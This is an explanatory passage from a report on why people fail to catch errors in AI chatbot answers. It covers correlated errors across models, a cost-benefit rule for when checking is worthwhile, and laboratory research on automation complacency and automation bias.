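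Answers can also mislead by leaving something out. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 questions, some simple and some on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A reader in Scotland could look up such a rule, confirm that it exists and still not realise it applies only in England.

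Full Fact found that a chatbot gave inconsistent answers in a handful of cases. A user might notice this by asking the same question again a day later, but repeating the question won't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### Asking a second model

A user who can't judge an answer might put the same question to another model. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is:

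p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Suppose that out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 50 and the second accepts 100. If their errors are independent, both accept 5, so the second model exposes 45 of the first model's 50 errors. If ρ is 0.3, both accept about 25 and the second model exposes only about half of the first model's errors, and if it shares all 50, it exposes none.

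Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available parameters and measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' answers. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests paired each false claim with a true opposite, so this share should be lower for ordinary answers, most of which are true. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but had almost no effect on how many errors the models shared, at least when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity.

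More accurate models may be less useful for checking each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker pairs, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models shared a developer. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, because two models that gave the same right answer would then be marked wrong.

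Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The panel provided about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so the panel's failure rate on plain facts could be quite different.

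*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain. Models can also give different wrong answers to the same problem, and a user who compared those answers would know that something was wrong.

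A second model probably helps most against arbitrary inventions, such as the dissertation titles in OpenAI's example, because models that are guessing are unlikely to make the same guess. But different models do sometimes invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, found that 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other invented items. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training data confuse different models in similar ways.

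Some evidence suggests that a strong model's errors can be more distinctive. In *HalluScore* (2026), GPT-5 often shared fewer than 35% of its hallucinated questions with another model, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet shared 62%. This is only weak evidence against the trend Kim and colleagues found, because GPT-5 also hallucinated on fewer questions, which leaves less room for overlap.

### Errors that have become easier to find

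Several changes in newer models should make errors more visible. When a model abstains, the user can see that she still needs an answer, whereas she might not notice a false one. A hedge can show her which claim to check. GPT-6 Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at reporting that its search tool didn't work. Citations show readers where to check a claim, and Illingworth says that asking for the original source and checking it takes him about two minutes.

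A model can abstain or hedge only when it detects its own uncertainty, so the errors that remain will tend to be stated confidently. Citations help only readers who check whether the source supports the claim, and in the *HalluHard* tests it often did not.

No study has tracked how noticeable errors are from one generation of commercial models to the next. Such a study would have to show similar people wrong answers from each generation, give them the same time and tools, and count how many they caught. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they compared small models before and after one kind of training. No one therefore knows whether people catch a larger or smaller share of errors from the models of late 2026 than they did from GPT-4.

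## When checking is worth the effort, and when fewer errors mean more that get through

Even an error that is easy to spot gets through if nobody checks for it. Checking takes time, and the more accurate a model is, the more of that time a user spends confirming correct answers. A sensible user therefore stops checking once a model is accurate enough.

### A rule for when to check

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs are wrong. A check costs c and has a catch probability q, the chance that it finds an error that is there. An uncaught error costs L more than one she catches in time. A check then saves pqL on average, so it pays when:

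pqL > c

Suppose a user loses 100 minutes to each uncaught error, and her checks take 3 minutes each and catch 90% of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 minutes on average, which is more than the 3 minutes it takes, so she checks everything. She misses 10% of the errors, so 0.5% of all outputs are uncaught errors.

She then switches to a better model with a 2% error rate. A check now saves only 1.8 minutes, so she stops checking and every error gets through. Uncaught errors have risen from 0.5% of outputs to 2%.

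She is still better off. With the old model, she spent 3 minutes checking each output and lost an average of 0.5 minutes to errors, for a total of 3.5 minutes. With the new model, she doesn't check and loses an average of 2 minutes per output to errors. If she had kept checking, each output would have taken 3.2 minutes in total.

She stops checking when the error rate drops below about 3.3%. Fewer errors get through than with the old model, which got 5% of outputs wrong, only if the rate drops below 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 3.3%, she lets more errors through than before, and she is right not to check.

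So she is not necessarily over-relying when she stops checking. But a study that counts how often people accept wrong outputs would find that she now over-relies four times as often. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) makes a similar point. Suppose an AI's answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and a user's best option is to accept them unchecked. If she does, her over-reliance score is still 0.15, because wrong answers count fully and partly right ones count half.

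### Checking less instead of stopping

The user above either checks an output fully or not at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who can choose how long to look. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The first few minutes are the most productive. A worker who knows the error rate should then check for:

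V = κ × ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/L

Below the error rate p†, the worker should not check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, and the loss is 600 minutes for an uncaught error and 10 for a caught one, so L is 590 minutes and p† is about 0.85%. She spends about 12 minutes checking each draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an uncaught error. A better model saves her time, but it does not reduce uncaught errors until the error rate is below 0.85%.

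This flat rate depends on the assumptions about how people search. If the worker stops as soon as she finds an error, the share of drafts with an uncaught error rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked nine figures in short financial briefs. The prompt gave the error rate and assigned costs to checks and uncaught errors, so that checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer checked either every figure or none, and it switched from none to all somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. That looks more like the user who stops abruptly than the worker who gradually checks less. But the reviewer was calculating from costs in its prompt, so its behavior is weak evidence about people.

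### How far checking has to fall

Different users have different stakes, so they stop checking at different error rates. Across all of them, the checking rate v, the share of outputs that people check, falls gradually as the error rate falls. Uncaught errors as a share of all outputs are:

U = p(1 − qv)

Here qv is the share of errors that people catch. As models improve, p falls, but 1 − qv rises because people check less. If q stays the same, U rises as p falls only when:

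elasticity of v with respect to p > (1 − qv)/(qv)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the checking rate falls when the error rate falls by 1%. The right-hand side is the number of errors people miss for each one they catch. If they catch half of all errors, it equals 1, so when the error rate falls by 1%, more errors get through only if checking falls by more than 1%. If they catch 80%, it equals 0.25, and a fall in checking of more than 0.25% is enough.

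The table shows how much checking has to fall, relative to its starting level, to cancel out a larger improvement.

| Share of errors caught before | Fall in checking that cancels a 10% fall in errors | Fall in checking that cancels a halving of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 100% |
| 80% | 3% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% |

Careful checkers can most easily lose the benefit of a better model by checking less. If a team catches 95% of errors and the model's errors halve, more errors will get through than before if the team checks 6% less. Someone who catches only half of the errors can stop checking altogether without letting more through.

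People cannot miss more errors than the model makes, so uncaught errors can rise only if the error rate falls by a smaller percentage than the share of errors people used to catch. GPT-6 Astra gave about half as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience as GPT-5.6 Sol. People who caught less than half of Sol's errors on questions like these would therefore have fewer uncaught errors with Astra, even if they stopped checking.

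Many users may be in that position. In the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators with three minutes per question caught only about a third of the trained models' wrong answers. A rise in uncaught errors is more plausible where people now check well, such as at a newspaper with a fact-checking desk.

All of this concerns the share of outputs that are uncaught errors. If that share halves but people use the model three times as much, the number of uncaught errors rises by half.

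### When someone else bears part of the loss

The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the whole loss from an error. Suppose half of the 100 minutes lost to an uncaught error falls on the user's client. Checking then saves the user time only when the error rate is above 6.7%, although it saves the two of them time overall when the rate is above 3.3%. The table gives the average time lost per output in minutes.

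| Error rate | Does the user check? | Uncaught errors | Cost to user | Cost to client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Yes | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 5% | No | 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2% | No | 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When the error rate falls from 8% to 5%, the user saves 0.9 minutes per output and the client loses 2.1, so the better model leaves them worse off by 1.2 minutes in total. This could not happen when the user bore the whole loss and knew the error rate. Even at 2%, the client is worse off than at 8%, because at 8% the user was still checking.

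In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find the same conflict between workers and employers. In their main numerical example, a worker does a task correctly 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer.

Suppose this worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, and doing the task herself takes 1.5 units of effort. If she hands it to the AI, she saves that effort but loses 1.4 units in expected success, so she comes out 0.1 ahead. The employer loses 2.6 units in expected success and saves only 0.45, because it bears 30% of the burden of her effort.

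If the AI had been right only 60% of the time, handing over the task would have cost the worker 2.1 units, and she would have kept doing it herself. The better AI therefore reduces the share of tasks done correctly from 75% to 65%, even though the worker is unbiased and knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Workers who are good at checking can hand over the same task and improve the employer's results.

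The work of checking can also fall on others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If an author skips a 3-minute check and 20 readers each do it instead, the readers spend an hour in total.

### Learning a rare error rate from experience

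Users rarely know a model's error rate on their own questions, so they estimate it from the outputs they've seen. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is 0.99^50, or about 60%. So even if they recognised every error, most users would have seen none after 50 outputs and might conclude that the model doesn't make any. Another 31% would have seen exactly one, which suggests an error rate of 2%, twice the real rate.

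This mistake is harmless when the stakes are low. In the first example, the user shouldn't check at a 1% error rate anyway. But if she loses 1,000 minutes to each uncaught error, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.33%. At 1%, she loses an average of 4 minutes per output if she keeps checking, and 10 if she stops after 50 correct outputs.

She would need far more evidence before she could safely stop checking. As Lijo explains, being 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold requires a run of error-free outputs. The length of that run is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.33% requires about 900 outputs, all carefully checked and all on the same kind of task. Few people will manage that before the model changes. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 after a month, and the new model guessed much more often.

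People also treat rare events differently when they learn about them from experience rather than from a description. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had one group read descriptions of pairs of gambles and another learn about the same gambles by drawing sample outcomes on a computer. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds took the certain loss, but most who drew samples took the gamble.

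The people who sampled tended to underweight rare outcomes, partly because they drew few samples and often saw the rare outcome fewer times than its probability implied, or not at all. Skipping a check is a similar gamble, since it saves a small, certain amount of effort but carries a small chance of a large loss. The experiment suggests that users who learn a model's reliability by using it will check less than users who know its error rate.

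Slides published by the National Academies describe an automation failure that occurs 0.1% of the time as one that "never" happens for the typical individual user. But a heavy user who asks ten questions a day would get a wrong answer about once every hundred days at that rate, and she might have stopped checking long before the first one.

Once a user stops checking, she also loses her best evidence of how accurate the AI is. In Biswas's simulation, users learn how good an AI is only by verifying its answers, and they overrate it when they accept answers unchecked. She may then not notice when a new version makes more errors, or when her own questions get harder.

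Over-reliance can get worse if seeing colleagues skip checks makes people more willing to skip them too. When Biswas added this effect to a simulation, users' over-reliance score on hard tasks with a poor AI rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Because the effect was built in, the result shows how much it could matter, but not how strong it is in a real office.

Overestimating a model's reliability can waste more time than underestimating it by the same factor. In Lijo's example, if the error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who believes the model is ten times more reliable than it is loses an extra 33.5 minutes per draft. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes.

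The same misjudgement had a large effect on Lijo's AI reviewer. With 30% of the briefs wrong, the reviewer let no wrong figures through when the prompt gave the true rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

### Not knowing which answers to check

An average error rate can hide large differences between questions. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are wrong overall, but the rate is 11% for the hardest tenth of questions and 1% for the rest. Using the times from the first example, people lose an average of 3.2 minutes per output if they check everything and 2 minutes if they check nothing.

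A user who can recognise the hardest tenth of outputs should check only those. Uncaught errors then fall to about 1% of outputs, and the average time lost falls to 1.3 minutes. If she checks a random tenth instead, uncaught errors fall only to 1.8%, and the average time lost rises to 2.1 minutes, although she does learn something about the model's error rate.

Most users probably fall between these cases. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found in an experiment that whether people verified a chatbot's answers depended more on their own attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, than on the answers themselves.

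The same problem arises within a long answer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers documents that each have a 50% chance of containing two false claims and otherwise contain none. A reader checks some of the claims and accepts the document if she finds nothing wrong. To be at least 80% sure that a document she accepts has no false claims, she has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. The longer document has no more errors on average, so the expected loss is the same, but it takes eight times as much checking, which raises c. Many readers who would check the short document will therefore reasonably accept the long one unchecked.

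### Whether people weigh costs in this way

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. They suggest that showing people an AI's explanations generally did not reduce over-reliance in earlier studies because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

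In five experiments, a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The AI's explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because following an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to check and when people earned more money for correct answers.

People therefore respond to c and L roughly as the rule predicts. But the experiments varied effort and reward, not how often the AI was wrong, so they don't show how closely people adjust to p. Users feel the effort of a check immediately but have to infer the error rate, so they may respond to it much less accurately.

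Economic models also predict the opposite adjustment, with more checking when a language model is worse. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) considers suppliers that pay a wholesale fee for a language model and pass its answers on to users. They can choose a cheap model that hallucinates 20% of the time or a more expensive one that hallucinates 13% of the time. When fewer than about 26% of users have a lot to lose from an error, the suppliers choose the cheap model and make up for its errors by checking more.

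Safety researchers call this kind of adjustment risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers in safer cars took more risks. Some of his data suggested that the rules saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians, who are in the same position as the client above.

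Cohen and Einav (2003) later found, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, that seat belts did reduce deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully.

A seat belt reduces L and a better model reduces p, and both make care less valuable. But drivers may gain little from carelessness, while a user saves several minutes each time she skips a check. Compensation could therefore be stronger with language models than with seat belts, but we can't estimate how strong from the road-safety studies.

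### Whether missed errors show complacency

If the best checking rate depends on p, q, L and c, a missed error does not prove that someone checked too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made this argument about complacency in 2000. An operator watching several displays cannot look at all of them constantly, so she will miss some failures even on the best schedule. To show that she was complacent, an investigator has to show that she looked less often than the optimal rate.

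They were partly concerned about blame, and wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). The user who stops checking at an error rate of 2% misses every error without being complacent.

SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an aviation safety reference page, reports critics' view that the optimal rate of checking is very hard to define rigorously for someone supervising a machine. If they are right, almost nobody could be shown to be complacent, even people who are.

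Researchers can sometimes tell that people check too little without knowing exactly how much checking is best. Suppose 1% of a model's legal citations are invented, and a 3-minute search per citation catches nine in ten of the invented ones. Checking is worth the time if filing an invented case does more harm, on average, than losing about five and a half hours of work, including any harm to the client. That is probably true of most court filings, so a lawyer who checks nothing is almost certainly checking too little.

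Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate how often people should check an automatic system in a flight simulation. Participants steered an aircraft, managed its fuel and watched gauges that the system usually corrected. According to their model, participants should have looked at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, whether the system corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%. People with the more reliable system looked less often than that, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system.

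The optimum is the same for both systems because the model measures loss as the percentage of failures a person misses, so missing two of two failures is as bad as missing seven of seven. If every missed failure counted as the same loss, as in the checking rule, people with the more reliable system would gain less from looking and should look less often. The same eye movements could then count as complacent under one measure of loss and sensible under the other.

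## How people monitor automation that almost never fails

The flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson analysed follows a design from the early 1990s. NASA already used "complacency" as a category of aircraft incident, but researchers had little evidence of how it affected people's performance. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first such evidence, from two experiments with 40 people in total.

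### Steering by hand while a machine watches the gauges

As in the earlier version, participants steered an aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, and had to catch any gauge malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. They did this on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

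After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability alternated. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the three-task version in detail, with results from 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the routine caught one, a red light came on and the routine fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. After ten seconds, the program reset the gauge whether or not the participant had responded.

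At high reliability, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions and left 2 for the participant. At low reliability, it caught 9 and left 7. The researchers told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. The alternating group did significantly better in all eleven blocks after that, catching more than 80% of failures from the fifth block onwards, while the constant group's detection stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant group then improved but did not catch up.

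Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions detected about the same share of the malfunctions it missed as people whose routine caught 56.25%. If both shares were exactly equal, uncaught malfunctions would have fallen in proportion to the routine's failures, with people using the better routine missing two for every seven that the others missed. But if the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each constant level, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

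The alternating group may well have missed fewer malfunctions than the constant high-reliability group, even though its automation was less reliable. The alternating routine left an average of 4.5 malfunctions per ten minutes for a person to catch, so someone who caught 80% of them would miss 0.9. The constant high-reliability routine left only two, but a person would have had to catch more than 55% of them to miss fewer than 0.9, and that group's detection rate was low.

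### Why constancy and other work matter

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and that view becomes harder to change if the device behaves the same way each time. If a routine always misses two malfunctions in ten minutes, people have no reason to revise their view of it until it suddenly misses seven.

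This does not explain why the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. The most likely reason is that the tasks compete for attention. A glance at the gauges takes time away from steering, where any lapse immediately shows as the aircraft drifting off target. With no other tasks, a glance takes time away from nothing else, so c in the earlier rule for when to check falls to nearly zero. Even someone who trusts the routine may as well keep looking.

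In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time and added occasional small deviations to the automation's work. Afterwards, people reported noticing half of the deviations in automatic steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and only 25% in fuel management. Only six people supervised each task, so the ranking of the tasks is uncertain, but in all three, people reported noticing too few deviations to have taken over safely with that knowledge alone.

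### When the machine fails only once

Automation that misses two malfunctions every ten minutes fails often. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late than when it came early. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used automation that was much more reliable than in the original experiments, and found that people detected fewer failures as reliability increased.

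Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Near-Perfect Automation* that researchers rarely study how people monitor near-perfect systems, although people will rely on such systems where the stakes are high. One reason is practical: a participant who sees one failure provides one yes-or-no result, so measuring a detection rate takes many participants. An experiment with two failures every ten minutes, by comparison, yields 24 results per person in two hours.

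In a 2021 study of simulated air traffic control, *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* by Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, automation detected aircraft on course to come too close to each other and missed only one pair. The researchers varied how reliable they told participants the automation would be, and in some cases said its reliability would change. Participants were better at detecting the miss when it came at a time they expected reliability to be low. They had no earlier failure to learn from, so what they had been told was enough to change how well they monitored.

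### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide errors from automation bias into two kinds. People make an error of omission if they overlook a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and an error of commission if they follow a wrong recommendation. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has studied both with a simulated spacecraft.

The simulation keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range until a part such as a valve breaks. An automated aid then raises the alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. To verify the diagnosis, participants click on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have to record a value every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

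Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students on this system and warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who were only warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.

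At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Having seen the aid miss alarms in training made no difference to this. Students who had seen it do so looked at more readings while it was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. People apparently learn which of a machine's functions has failed and go on trusting the rest.

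The analysis included only 23 students, so the percentages are rough. The checking records still help explain the errors of commission. Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

### The same fault with and without an aid

These figures don't show how people would have done without an aid, a comparison that *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) included. In its first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of an aid, and 14 diagnosed every fault themselves. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

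So students did much worse with the aid than without it when it was wrong, but better with it over the whole run. Students with the aid sent the correct repair order for nearly all of the 18 routine faults, compared with about 91% for those without it. Across all 19 faults, students with the aid averaged about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each, and those without it about 1.7.

That advantage depends on how often the aid fails. If people went on accepting 43% of its wrong diagnoses, the aid would do more harm than good once it was wrong in more than about one case in five. People would probably become more suspicious well before then, so the aid could be wrong somewhat more often and still be useful.

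In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated from many experiments that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. This figure is an average, and the limit for any one task depends on how well people do it unaided. For example, someone who could not name the engineer of an old railway bridge may gain from a source that is right only half the time, provided she treats its answer as a lead to follow up.

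### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out why. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had checked too little, and five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower.

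Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. The others either skipped part of the check or completed it without taking in the result. Someone who measured only the checking rate would have counted the inattentive checks as good ones, although their catch probability was close to zero.

### What one failure teaches

The second experiment also tested how experience with the aid changes people's behaviour. Each student saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Half of the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many in each group of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

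| Correct diagnoses just before | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to less than 5%. It also sharply reduced their trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students did not check less as their trust recovered, so trust is a poor guide to whether someone is still checking. Those who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the essential readings throughout the session, compared with 92% for the others.

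A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to follow the wrong one. This is weak evidence against the idea, which Bainbridge proposed without data, that reliable automation alone makes people poor monitors. It is weak because 20 diagnoses over two hours is a very short record compared with months of daily use. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that take months or years to develop at work may not appear in a laboratory.

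When an automated aid fails less often, the number of failures people overlook may not fall in proportion, because they are more likely to overlook the first failure than later ones. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first missed alarm, but only 22% overlooked the second. If the aid had missed only the first alarm, its failures would have halved, but the average number each student overlooked would have fallen by only about a fifth, from 1.0 to 0.8, because most students were already prepared for the second.

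This arithmetic applies only if the same person would have encountered both failures and finds out about the first. In the spacecraft simulation, participants find out that a diagnosis was wrong because the warning light stays red after a wrong repair order.

### More automation, harder failures

Machines can also take over more of a task without becoming more reliable. An aid might only gather information, or it might also analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out. Researchers call how much of the task an aid takes over its degree of automation. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, especially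 if it had also recommended what to do.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which several of them co-wrote. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34, though only nine of the studies measured this). The trade-off was stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

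Most participants in those studies were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts it would decline. They also found no effect of automation on workload or on how the crews coped with failures. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

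Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The most serious is that the automation itself never failed. It guided the crews through test procedures, and the fault was in a plant valve. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that would be little evidence of what happens when the aid is wrong. They also objected that the study tested awareness by having crews identify which readings were important instead of report the current readings, and that it did not measure routine performance. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect. Finally, the crews reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

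In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect applies to real work with complex systems. The objection about the valve seems right, so the nuclear study does not refute the effect. But the 2014 results came mostly from students and cannot establish how large the effect is among professionals.

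A lower hallucination rate makes a chatbot more reliable without increasing its degree of automation, so the lumberjack effect does not predict that people will miss more of its errors just because it makes fewer of them. The effect is more relevant when people go from asking a model for information to letting it make decisions or send emails.

### From gauges to paragraphs

Findings about how often people glance at a display, or how their detection declines during a long watch, apply poorly to reading a chatbot's answer. In the flight simulation, people watched four gauges and each failure lasted ten seconds, so anyone who didn't look in that time missed it. A false sentence stays on the screen, where the reader can return to it at any time.

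The Berlin experiments are a closer match, because each diagnosis was a separate claim that a person could verify before acting on it. In the 2012 experiments, students kept checking more than 90% of the essential readings. That rate is a poor guide to what chatbot users will do, because the students had spent hours learning which readings settled which diagnosis, researchers were recording every click, and most checks took only two to four readings. Even so, the students checked less completely when checking took more effort, going from about 98% of the essential readings for the simplest faults to 91% for the hardest. Chatbot users often have to find the evidence themselves, which takes even more effort.

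Chatbot users also get much less feedback, since they learn nothing from an error that nobody points out. Many users may accept their first error long before they notice one.

If people learn about each of a chatbot's functions separately, as the students did with the aid, even an obvious failure will have a limited effect on how much they check. A lawyer caught citing a case the chatbot invented may look up every citation from then on but still accept its summaries of long contracts without opening the contracts. This extrapolates from a few dozen engineering students, but it is plausible.

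An alarm or a diagnosis is also much simpler than a page of prose. The spacecraft aid named one fault, and the readings either fitted it or did not. A chatbot's answer can contain many claims, and a reader may have to check each one separately. Errors of omission are also harder to define. When a model reviews a contract and does not mention a dangerous clause, no instrument shows the omission, and the reader would have to study the contract herself to know that anything was missing.

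Training does not necessarily protect people, since even pilots followed wrong advice about ice. But operators usually know how their system works, and many can learn when it fails. Members of the public have to work this out from the answers they get. In most of the laboratory studies, failures came at random, so participants could learn only how often they happened. Chatbot errors follow patterns, such as being more common on obscure topics, and the air traffic control study suggests that people could monitor better if someone told them when to expect errors.

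The finding about competing tasks is the most likely to carry over to chatbots. Few people use a chatbot only to verify its answers. They use it while writing a report or answering a client, and that work has a deadline and visible results, as the steering did.

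## Why rare targets are missed even by people who are looking

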